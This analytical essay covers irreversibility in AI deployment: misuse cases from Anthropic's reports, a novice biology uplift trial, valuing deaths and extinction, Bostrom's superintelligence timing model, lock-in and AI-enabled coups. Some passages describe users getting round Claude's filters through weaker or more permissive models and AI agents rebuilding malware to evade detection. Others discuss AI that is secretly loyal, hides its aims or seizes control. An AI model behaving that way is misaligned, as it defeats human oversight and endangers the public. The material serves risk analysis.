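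An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that people can still learn a great deal about weapon design from documents. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design on paper. They did not have to obtain the fuel or build the device, so the experiment provides little evidence about the practical skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

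Skills also do not fade while people keep using them. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament last, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions that sustain a weapons programme. Irreversibility is the goal for Ritchie, and reaching it would take a deliberate effort by the states that own the weapons.

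### Biology and software

The argument applies only partly to biology. Growing cells without contaminating them, or noticing that they are unhealthy, takes practice, and written instructions may not be enough, which makes dangerous knowledge harder for a beginner to use. But these skills will not die out, because universities, hospitals and vaccine makers teach them to new people every year and have good reasons to continue. Unlike closing bomb laboratories, ending the teaching of laboratory biology would require a country to give up much of medicine.

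The argument is weakest for software. Anyone who copies a working program can run it without understanding it. Attackers used to need skill to adapt their tools to each target, but AI can increasingly supply that skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a lone activist with stolen access keys, several financially motivated criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic believes these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

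Anthropic judged attacks it saw through its own service, so it may have missed attackers who needed no AI. Still, if software can do an expert's work, the danger no longer goes away when the experts retire. Defenders have to rely on fixing the flaws that attackers exploit.

### AI as a route for knowledge

A paper gives every reader the same text, whereas an AI model can answer follow-up questions, explain unfamiliar words and suggest why an attempt failed. Unless the weights are public, the developer can stop these answers, but it cannot take back what users have already learned or built.

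Anthropic reports that a group in northern Yemen used its model Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The company blocked many of the group's requests and eventually banned its accounts. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude. The group had also test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, so the ban may have denied it help it still needed.

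Knowledge can also spread through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if few of the exchanges concern those subjects, and it does not inherit the original model's safeguards. It could also keep running after Claude was shut down.

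### A trial with 153 novices

Written tests cannot show whether an AI model can give a beginner practical laboratory skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

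The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Using a harmless substitute, they worked on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete it with AI and 12% without.

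The results on partial progress were less reassuring. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in this range, which runs from a moderate hindrance to a large help. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

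The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with this many participants and so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. That is barely above the worked example's requirement that tests catch one third of real harms.

The results also support MacKenzie and Spinardi less clearly than the low completion rates suggest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn such skills by watching others. But more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks with no teacher, and experts had expected the lack of a teacher to make this hard. Some of the skill that people call tacit may have been hard to learn without a teacher only because nobody had filmed it.

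Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the study ended. The models often recommended the wrong materials or genetic sequences, mistakes that newer biology tools make less often. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Future novices may be better at getting help from AI.

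Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers provided the laboratory and supplies, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. So a developer cannot use the result to judge how much a 2026 model would help a novice. That would take a new trial, preferably a larger one.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Trained scientists already face a much lower practical barrier. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of working scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

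One researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, the subject of the 2011 dispute. Anthropic's filters blocked the most dangerous requests on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which the company thinks gave mainly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Two further cases involved designing toxins by computer, work that can also lead to medicines. The filters let most of that work through because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons.

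The remaining case shows that a ban may achieve little. A platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and the company banned the accounts involved. The platform's operator was back within days. It later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and the research continued.

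Anthropic says these cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. When it examined a month of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check its judgement because it withheld the names of the scientists, countries and biological agents. Anthropic also sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that advanced biological abilities are safe only in programmes for trusted users.

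Even so, the disclosure covers people the trial left out. A novice may fail because they cannot recognise a bad answer or carry out a good one, but a virologist with a secure laboratory can do both and mainly needs time and ideas. Anthropic says tests clearly placed Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company no longer gives that assurance for its newest models.

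### Publishing, withholding and sharing

Publishing dangerous knowledge can rarely be undone, while withholding it leaves the option of publishing later. Publication therefore resembles the irreversible deployment in the worked example, where deploying immediately was worth 4 and waiting one period to learn the truth was worth 8.

If somebody else publishes the same knowledge by the end of the first period, withholding it delays its spread by only one period. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of this lowers the value of withholding by 0.6. Withholding is still better unless the probability exceeds two thirds.

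The case for secrecy is much weaker if attackers may already have the knowledge, because if they do, secrecy keeps it only from defenders. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability that they have it raises the value of publishing now by 1.6. If waiting would not reveal whether they have it, publishing now is better when that probability is above 25%. Anyone who wants to withhold a finding should therefore ask who else probably knows it already and whether those people might misuse it.

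Secrecy harms defenders even when attackers don't have the information. Health officials cannot look for a mutation they have never heard of, and other scientists cannot find errors in data they cannot see. People may also die because withheld knowledge delays a vaccine. These losses can be as permanent as the harm from publication, and they are harder to notice because nobody can point to the paper that would have prevented them.

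Sharing the details with vetted people could preserve many of the benefits that would be lost by withholding them from everyone. If it preserved half of the benefits and nothing leaked, withholding the details from everyone else would be worth 14 in the example instead of 8. In 2012 the NSABB called such a system a critical need, and Anthropic's proposed programmes for trusted users would apply the same idea to models. But each recipient could leak the details, and excluded scientists may suspect that the selection is political.

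Software researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the program's maker first and publish the details once the maker has repaired it or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. This suits software, where repairs are quick, but a system for sharing details about a biological virus might have to keep them secret for years.

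## Judging deaths, mass casualties and extinction

Death is irreversible, whether an engineered virus or a car crash causes it, but irreversibility alone is not enough reason to forbid an activity. Traffic kills about 40,000 Americans a year, and officials still build highways. They weigh the deaths against the benefits by putting a monetary value on small risks of death. The same method suits many AI systems, but it leaves out a great deal when a system could kill everyone.

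### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death that together prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million and has since grown with prices and real incomes.

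Suppose a safety measure lowers each person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 for it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) points out that people already make such trade-offs, because safety affects which jobs they take and which products they buy.

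The same calculation works for an AI system. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency might save a group of hospitals $50 million a year but raise the risk of death for each of a million patients by 1 in 500,000. On average, two more patients would die each year, which counts as a loss of $28.4 million, so the system would pass the test by $21.6 million.

The $14.2 million figure reflects what people would pay to reduce their own risk, and it does not show that a hospital may impose a risk on patients to save itself money. It also applies only to small risks, since hardly anyone would agree to be killed for $14.2 million.

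### Counting each death once

People who pay to avoid a risk of death know that death is permanent, so the amount they pay already reflects that. An analyst who adds a premium because deaths cannot be undone counts the same loss twice.

This mistake can change a decision. In the running example, deploying reversibly is worth 10 and waiting to learn the truth is worth 8. If the units are millions of dollars, the possible damage of 40 a period is equivalent to nearly three deaths. If the analyst adds 50% to the damage because deaths are irreversible, they will value deploying reversibly at only 6, and the developer will wait when it should have deployed.

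Irreversibility needs separate attention if somebody could still reduce people's exposure to the danger. In the example, giving up the ability to withdraw the system lowers the value of deploying from 10 to 4. That loss would be the same if the damage were burnt warehouses rather than deaths, and the earlier comparison of options already includes it.

Other reasons may justify giving some deaths extra weight. For example, many people object more to a risk that someone else imposes on them than to one they choose. An analyst who shares that view should say so and adjust the figure openly.

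### Mass death and extinction

A one-in-a-million chance of killing every American means 340 deaths on average. The official value of a statistical life values these at about $4.8 billion, the same as the certain deaths of 340 people. It therefore puts a high dollar value on preventing even tiny risks of extinction, but it counts extinction only as a large number of deaths.

Societies can recover from very large numbers of deaths. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population took well over a century to return to its earlier size. But the survivors could still bury the dead and change their laws, and their descendants eventually learned what had caused the disease. Deaths on that scale cause further deaths, because hospitals fill up and harvests fail, and an analyst should count these too.

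Extinction fails all three tests of reversibility, since nobody remains to stop the cause, repair the damage or choose differently. It also ends learning, which violates the assumption in the models of learning by deploying that people who see a harm will act on what they have seen.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. With today's population, the first war would leave about 83 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany. The second war would kill them too and prevent all later births. If humanity would otherwise have lasted 100,000 more years with 100 million births a year, 10 trillion people would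 never be born, more than a thousand times the number alive now.

Parfit was right about what most people think. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked participants to compare no disaster, a disaster that killed 80% of people, and one that killed everyone. Only about a quarter thought the greater difference was between the last two. About three quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future. So part of the disagreement is about what people expect the future to be like.

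Two widely used definitions of existential catastrophe reflect Parfit's view. Bostrom defined it as the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both include a permanent tyranny in which nobody dies early. A disaster that killed 99% of people would count only if the survivors could never recover. Someone assessing an AI system therefore needs to estimate the chance of recovery as well as the number of deaths.

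### Precaution against the worst case

Sunstein proposed two precautionary principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). For irreversible harms, society should pay something to keep its options open, which is the reasoning behind quasi-option value. For catastrophic harms, it should take special measures against the worst case even when officials cannot say how likely it is.

Sunstein gave two grounds for the second principle. First, people tend to neglect very large losses that are unlikely, so they underestimate the expected damage. Second, sometimes nobody has a sound basis for assigning a probability, and it can then make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. He did not think that every imaginable catastrophe justifies any expense, and he thought officials should still ask what a precaution costs and what dangers it creates.

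Sunstein had already shown in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a less careful principle, which requires us to avoid anything that might do grave harm, may leave us with no permitted option. Suppose a regulator is considering an AI system that designs vaccines. Somebody might use it to design a pathogen, but without it the world might have no vaccine in the next pandemic. The principle forbids both releasing the system and withholding it. Sunstein argued that people often miss this contradiction because they notice only one of the two dangers.

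Stephen Gardiner (2006) offered a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle*. He would use maximin only if nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they find unacceptable. Under these conditions, maximin would rule out accepting an unknown risk of extinction to make a chatbot slightly more entertaining. It is unclear whether maximin should apply to a system that might save many lives, because people care a great deal about that gain.

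### The deaths that delay fails to prevent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that the gain from superintelligence could be large enough to justify enormous risks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and a later launch would come too late for many of those who die during the delay. He compares humanity to a heart patient who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery.

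He takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

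(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. At exactly 97%, launching gives people 42 years on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. But that average comes entirely from a 3% chance of an immensely long life.

The table gives the highest risk at which launching immediately still beats never launching. The middle column contains Bostrom's figures, and the right-hand column applies the discounting formula from his appendix.

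| Life after a successful launch | All years count equally | Later years discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years, each twice as good | 67% | 58% |

Discounting matters so much because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. At a 3% annual discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as one today.

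### Waiting for a safer launch

Launching now or never are not the only choices, because researchers could use a delay to make the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, people keep dying at a yearly rate m₀ until the launch and at the lower rate m₁ afterwards. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate r. Launching is best once that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

At that point, a further year of safety work would save fewer years of life than people would lose by waiting for it.

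Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. The best wait is then eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If safety work achieves nothing, launching at once is best in the model even at a risk of 95%, because waiting would not lower the risk.

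Discounting at 3% lengthens these delays. From a starting risk of 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years, and if the risk is 50% and safety work achieves nothing, never launching is best. Bostrom also runs a version in which life after the launch is twice as good and people are mildly averse to risk. From a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is then 8.4 years, and the launch still carries a 20.6% chance that everyone dies.

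The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The 40-year average is reasonable, but most of the deaths come later, as people age, and only those that occur during a short delay matter for judging it. With 0.75% in the formula, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to 6%, and the delay from a starting risk of 20% becomes about 11 years instead of eight months. The delay would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

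The best date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already faces the same risk of death that everyone would face after the launch in the model, so she gains almost no safety from an earlier date. An 80-year-old has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of dying within the year. With that death rate and the same safety progress, launching is the better choice under the formula at any risk below about 32%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would make the best date earlier.

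### Pausing at the last stage

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment. He argues that researchers can learn much more once they can study the finished system than while guessing what it will look like.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. Safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If the starting risk is 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. The best pause lasts less than four months if the starting risk is 5%, and just over six years if it is 80% or more.

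If developers could also choose how fast to build the system, speeding up is the better choice in many of his scenarios, because finishing earlier brings forward both the medical gains and the most productive safety work. These results depend on assumed rates of progress that nobody has measured.

Tests help only modestly. Bostrom assumes that a system with a risk of 20% fails each test 20% of the time, so a single test can hardly distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. In the scenario above, with the starting risk unknown, the option to test lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Better tests would help more, but only if the people in charge acted on bad results.

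Pausing so late requires good timing. Clark, who works at Anthropic, says in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife. A pause before full deployment also does not prevent harm that starts earlier, such as the break-in at Hugging Face or the theft of a finished system's weights. If the catastrophe could begin inside the laboratory, developers would have to slow down before they finished the system.

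Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Hardware might keep improving during a pause, so progress afterwards would be more sudden and more dangerous. He prefers that a leading developer use up its own lead by pausing, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months, shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his models.

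### Leaving out future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects mainly that the paper ignores future generations. If nobody extends human life, everyone alive today will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, but they will leave descendants only if humanity survives. The surgery comparison leaves out this difference, since a patient's death on the operating table does not end humanity.

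We can see how much this matters by including future people in the same formula. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of deploying a superintelligent system against the protection it would give from other threats, such as nuclear weapons. If the aim is humanity's survival, the danger of waiting is the yearly risk that another threat causes extinction, rather than the rate at which individuals die. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would end it. If safety work still removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to just under 1%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes about 29 years.

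So the choice between an eight-month delay and a 29-year one can depend on whether future people count. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues that they do, because other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. If that is right, the prospect of happy future generations can be an additional reason to prevent extinction. Many people reject such a duty, but they can still want humanity to continue.

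Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, though it might be part of a better theory. Haggstrom finds this too convenient. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting half of the analysis first, when policymakers might act on it.

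### Who would accept the gamble?

Haggstrom also doubts that people want what is good for them according to the model. He expects that the average person would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but the model's assumptions about risk do look generous.

Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Under his main setting for risk aversion, which he takes from research in health economics, a person would also refuse the coin flip. But that person would accept the gamble if the chance of dying were 40%, and I suspect most people would still refuse.

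 Applied to the original choice between 40 years and 1,400, this setting lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A surgeon asks the patient, whereas a launch would expose everyone on Earth to the risk, including people who had refused. Haggstrom thinks the developer should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom replied online to a related objection that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide. That is reasonable for an analysis, but a company could not use the result as permission to launch.

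### Assumed medical gains

The figure of 1,400 years is an assumption about what superintelligence would achieve, and no trial supports it. But doubt about the medicine lowers the acceptable risk less than one might expect. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of extending lives that much and otherwise changed nothing, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 77%. With a 1% chance, the limit would be 25%. A small chance of an enormous gain can raise the average a lot, which is a reason to distrust the average as a guide to such a decision.

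The comparison also depends on what medicine would achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom notes that the best launch date could be much later if ordinary research, or less capable AI, produced effective treatments for ageing. He suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. Developers can pursue some of these treatments with systems that are much easier to withdraw, so delaying superintelligence need not delay every treatment.

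### How much risk growth could justify

The economist Charles Jones (2024) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much existential risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year of use. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the income it has gained.

Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. Jones puts the current value at about 6. The official American figure of $14.2 million, spread over 40 years, is $355,000 a year, which is also about six times what the average American consumes. As people get richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value rises until it reaches 10.

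How quickly it rises depends on γ, the measure of relative risk aversion from the earlier discussion of learning. If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, over which time incomes grow about 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a total extinction risk of just over 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the limit would be 5, below the current value, so society should not start.

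Bostrom notes that the total risk Jones's planner would tolerate rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. With γ at 2, even unlimited income would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%, because each extra dollar soon adds almost nothing to welfare. Doubling everyone's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50% if all years counted equally, even with no rise in income. Both limits leave out future people. A developer therefore cannot justify a substantial risk of extinction by economic growth alone. It would need evidence that its system will extend lives and that a safer system could not do so soon enough.

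## Judging entrenched control

In Jones's model, society can stop using AI whenever the danger outweighs the benefit. But people lose that power if the system belongs to a ruler nobody can remove, or if the economy can no longer run without it. Entrenched control therefore fails the third test of reversibility. It usually fails the other two as well, because people who cannot change course cannot withdraw what harms them or make anyone repair the damage.

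Lock-in is a situation that the people living in it can no longer change. Writers on technology also use the word for milder cases. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and is still standard, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mentions railways. The United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory sped the spread of the one that became standard. Such standards last mainly because everyone would have to switch together. A country that cared enough could still change them, but people under an entrenched government may have no means of acting, however much they care.

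Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, instead defines lock-in by predictability, so a feature of the future is locked in once far fewer outcomes have a real chance than before. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.) By this definition of lock-in, a society that had thought about its values for centuries and settled on them would be locked in, even if it remained open to changing its mind. When judging a deployment, whether people could still change course matters more than whether they are likely to.

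Entrenched control could belong to a person or small group, a state or company that outlasts its leaders, or AI systems that no longer take instructions from anyone.

### How regimes have ended

Rulers have wanted permanent control before, but none has achieved it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask what ended past regimes and whether the same causes would still end a regime with advanced AI.

| What has ended control | Example | How advanced AI could remove it |
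|---|---|---|
| Succession | Bryan Caplan argues that leaders' deaths were by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China | AI systems do not age, and their owners can keep copies |
| Defection by soldiers and officials | Romania's army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989 | Machines that obey one person replace the people who might refuse |
| Dependence on workers | Strikes in 1980 forced Poland's government to accept the Solidarity union | Machines keep the economy running through a strike |
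| Outside pressure | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | One government covers the world, or one country gets too far ahead for others to challenge |

Outside pressure can weaken entrenched control without an invasion. Caplan also argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

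Removing one of these causes does little to prolong a regime. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when *AGI and Lock-in* cited it, indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If each of the four causes independently ended regimes at a rate of 2% a year, a regime would last 12.5 years on average. Removing one cause would raise the average to about 17 years, removing two to 25, and removing three to 50. With all four removed, the regime would last indefinitely.

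The last remaining check is therefore the most valuable, and a country that still has several can easily underrate the loss of another. The real causes are also not independent. A government that replaced its soldiers, officials and workers with the same AI system would remove two of the four at once.

### Seizing power with few supporters

A coup usually needs many people's cooperation. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could reduce that number to a handful, or even one. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which is far beyond the AI of 2025.

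In mature democracies, coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Military robots that obeyed the head of state above the law would remove this protection. Designers could cause this unintentionally by training a military system to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief without settling which comes first when the two conflict. This would matter even if only part of the army were automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

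A company executive could instead gain control through AI systems that are secretly loyal to the executive. The executive would first replace the firm's engineers with AI that follows orders, then have it build new systems that serve the executive while appearing to serve customers. Each generation would build the next in the same way, until an army bought the result. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. In 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and inserting it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Both obstacles shrink if AI does the engineering, but AI should also get better at finding hidden loyalties, and nobody knows whether concealment or detection will improve more.

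The third danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is exclusive access to the best systems. If only a few people have it, they can plan and hack with abilities nobody else can match. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and when progress is fast, a few months could be an enormous lead.

Whoever approves a deployment can help reduce each of these dangers. Governments can buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Outside auditors can search for secret loyalties if they can see the training data and code. Developers can share their strongest systems with several independent bodies, which spreads power without publishing the weights. A determined leader could remove many of these protections. One reply is that nobody can remove all of them alone, and that protections may stop people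 from contemplating a coup in the first place. This reply is persuasive only for protections put in place before the systems are built.

AI systems themselves could end up in control. A plotter who relied on AI that only pretended to be loyal might win power and then lose it to the AI. Even without a plot, people could permanently lose power to AI systems if developers keep making them more capable without learning to control their aims. Such systems would not age or need soldiers' consent. They would still need electricity, chips and repairs, so people would keep some hold over them until robots could provide these.

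### How long could it last?

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that an institution built on AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. According to the paper, the institution would have to preserve its goals, keep acting on them, and stop anyone from overthrowing it.

Preserving the goals looks like the easiest part. If a regime stores its goals in three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption, and follows the majority, the majority is corrupt about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%. Spreading the copies around the world protects them from local disasters.

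Acting on the goals is harder, because an AI system has to learn about a changing world, and learning might change what it wants. The institution could often reset its systems to a tested state, have fresh copies judge difficult cases, and assign some systems to supervise others. But the calculations above hold only if errors are independent, and copies of one system share its flaws, so they can all make the same mistake. Perfect copying also doesn't settle how an old goal applies to a situation its makers never imagined. An institution that was worried enough might avoid such situations by halting technological and philosophical progress altogether.

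The last part of the argument assumes that the institution already dominates the world economically and militarily, because a stagnant regime would otherwise be vulnerable to any rival that kept developing. This assumption also makes the technical problem easier, since an institution without competitors can use slow and expensive methods to make its systems obey. Without that dominance, both parts of the argument are much weaker.

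Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge much of this. They claim that lasting control is feasible but say little about how likely it is, and they call the part about stable goals less certain than the other two. Holden Karnofsky uses the idea to argue that this could be humanity's most important century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists it among the weakest points of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

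History is weaker evidence against permanent control than it seems, because every past regime depended on mortal leaders and human helpers. Most decisions also don't depend on whether control could last a million years. A regime that lasts 60 years is irreversible for nearly every adult living under it at the start, and lasting that long would require much less reliable machinery.

### Losing control without a coup

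People could also give up control gradually, through steps that are each sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. People control institutions explicitly through voting and consumer choice, and implicitly because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over this work, institutions can keep running while ordinary people's wishes count for less.

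Suppose a tax office lets an AI system assess returns, and then stops training assessors. Companies replace most of their staff with AI, so wages bring in less tax and the government comes to depend on a few AI firms for revenue. Legislators who want to restrain those firms now risk losing that revenue, and they rely on AI to draft the bill. A minister could have reversed any of these steps at the time by recruiting some staff or signing a new contract. Reversing all of them would mean rebuilding the civil service, the tax base and the labour market together, when few people remember how they worked.

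*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people's checks on companies and the state weaken together. People normally restrain companies through the state, and put pressure on the state through their spending power or labour. If economic power moves to AI, that power also shapes what people read and which laws pass, so one institution is less able to correct another.

Oil states are a partial precedent for citizens losing economic leverage over their government. A government funded by oil needs little tax from its citizens, and many such governments largely ignore them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Losing economic leverage seems to be less dangerous where people have already secured political power.

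Jedlička objects that these scenarios treat people as onlookers. He reads *Gradual Disempowerment* as including feedback that worsens the loss of control but none that slows it. Workers have resisted new technology before, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. He also thinks disempowerment is unlikely to unfold the same way worldwide, because the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may handle the shock differently from the United States or China.

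He is right that people will resist. But he acknowledges that the machine-breakers mostly lost, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed writers. A strike puts little pressure on anyone if nobody needs the strikers' work. So resistance is good evidence that societies can reverse the early steps, but not the late ones. Differences between countries are a stronger reason for hope, because a country that kept its skills and elections could show others an alternative, as the West did for those Soviet party members.

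Jedlička also expects opposition from the other side, where workers, suppliers and investors whose income depends on AI could form a bloc to defend it. Conflict between the two camps might break out well before AI reaches the abilities that people fear. Such a crisis might halt a dangerous deployment, or it might give a government an excuse to rush one through under emergency powers.

### Collingridge's dilemma

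The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people see the need, change is expensive, slow and difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that this is partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and those who gain from it obstruct control.

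The dilemma weakens the case for learning by deploying. If the use that reveals a harm also makes the system harder to withdraw, people may discover the harm too late to act on it.

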